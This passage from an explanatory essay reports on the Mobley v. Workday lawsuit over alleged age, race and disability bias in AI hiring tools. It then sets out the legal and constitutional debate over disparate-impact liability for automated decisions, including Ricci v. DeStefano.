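The most closely watched hiring case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in northern California. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software had rejected more than 100 of his applications. His amended complaint alleges that Workday's screening tools rely on biased training data and pick up employers' existing preferences. He claims that if an employer disfavours members of a protected group, the tools will recommend fewer of them. The alleged mechanism is the same as in the women's club example, but it has not been proven in court.

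Judge Rita Lin has ruled mainly on who can sue and under which laws. In July 2024, she held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to its software the job of advancing or rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint did not plausibly show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The case therefore depends on disparate impact, a kind of claim that federal agencies are abandoning.

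In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to receive notice and join. She ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. That law is easier for defendants to satisfy than Title VII, because they can win by showing that a reasonable factor other than age caused the disparity. In June, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

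The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings of 10 November in which Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday also asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined. It also points out that the case involves three different features, which compare a resume with a job posting, measure how well an application matches the position, and find past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

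This makes training data important even before anyone has examined them for bias. If one model scored everybody the same way, a single analysis could show whether it disadvantaged older applicants. But if the features learned from different records and employers configured them differently, one feature might have a disparate impact and another none. In the pymetrics data, the average gap was modest but the gaps at particular positions were much larger, so a combined figure for all of Workday's customers might also overstate or understate the disparity in particular cases.

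The hearing on whether to certify the classes is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Mills gives 9 March as the date for the motion to break up the age collective. No court has found that any of Workday's tools discriminates.

### The argument over disparate impact

Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that it covers discrimination that nobody can trace to a motive. Many commenters on the Regulation B proposal thought this especially important for automated lending, where intent is hard to prove.

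The FTC replies that laws against disparate treatment are enough, because judges have long experience of recognizing when a neutral explanation hides discrimination. That may work against a company that deliberately chose a proxy, but not against the firm in the women's club example, which had nothing to hide behind a neutral explanation. Its managers were prejudiced, but the people who trained the model may not have known it, and the model would keep rejecting women after those managers had left.

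The FTC also objects that almost any policy affects some group more than another, which gives officials great freedom to choose whom to accuse. The premise is largely right, because groups differ in education, income and much else. For the same reason, an unequal selection rate doesn't prove that a model is unfair, as the lending and college examples show. The law lets the company justify the disparity, but critics say this defence is so uncertain that companies adjust their results by race to avoid being sued. The CFPB adds that the threat of liability may deter lenders from adopting new methods that would expand credit, although it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

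The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because a company that changes a policy over its effect on racial groups has based a decision partly on race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about the firefighters' exams that Feldman and colleagues used in their tests. New Haven had thrown out the results because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

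Searching for a less discriminatory model also means choosing a model partly by its racial results, even though the finished model never receives anyone's race. But the majority in *Ricci* said Title VII permits designing a test beforehand to give everyone a fair opportunity, and distinguished this from discarding a test after people had taken it. Comparing models before any of them has scored an applicant looks more like designing a test. Replacing a model after seeing who passed carries more legal risk.
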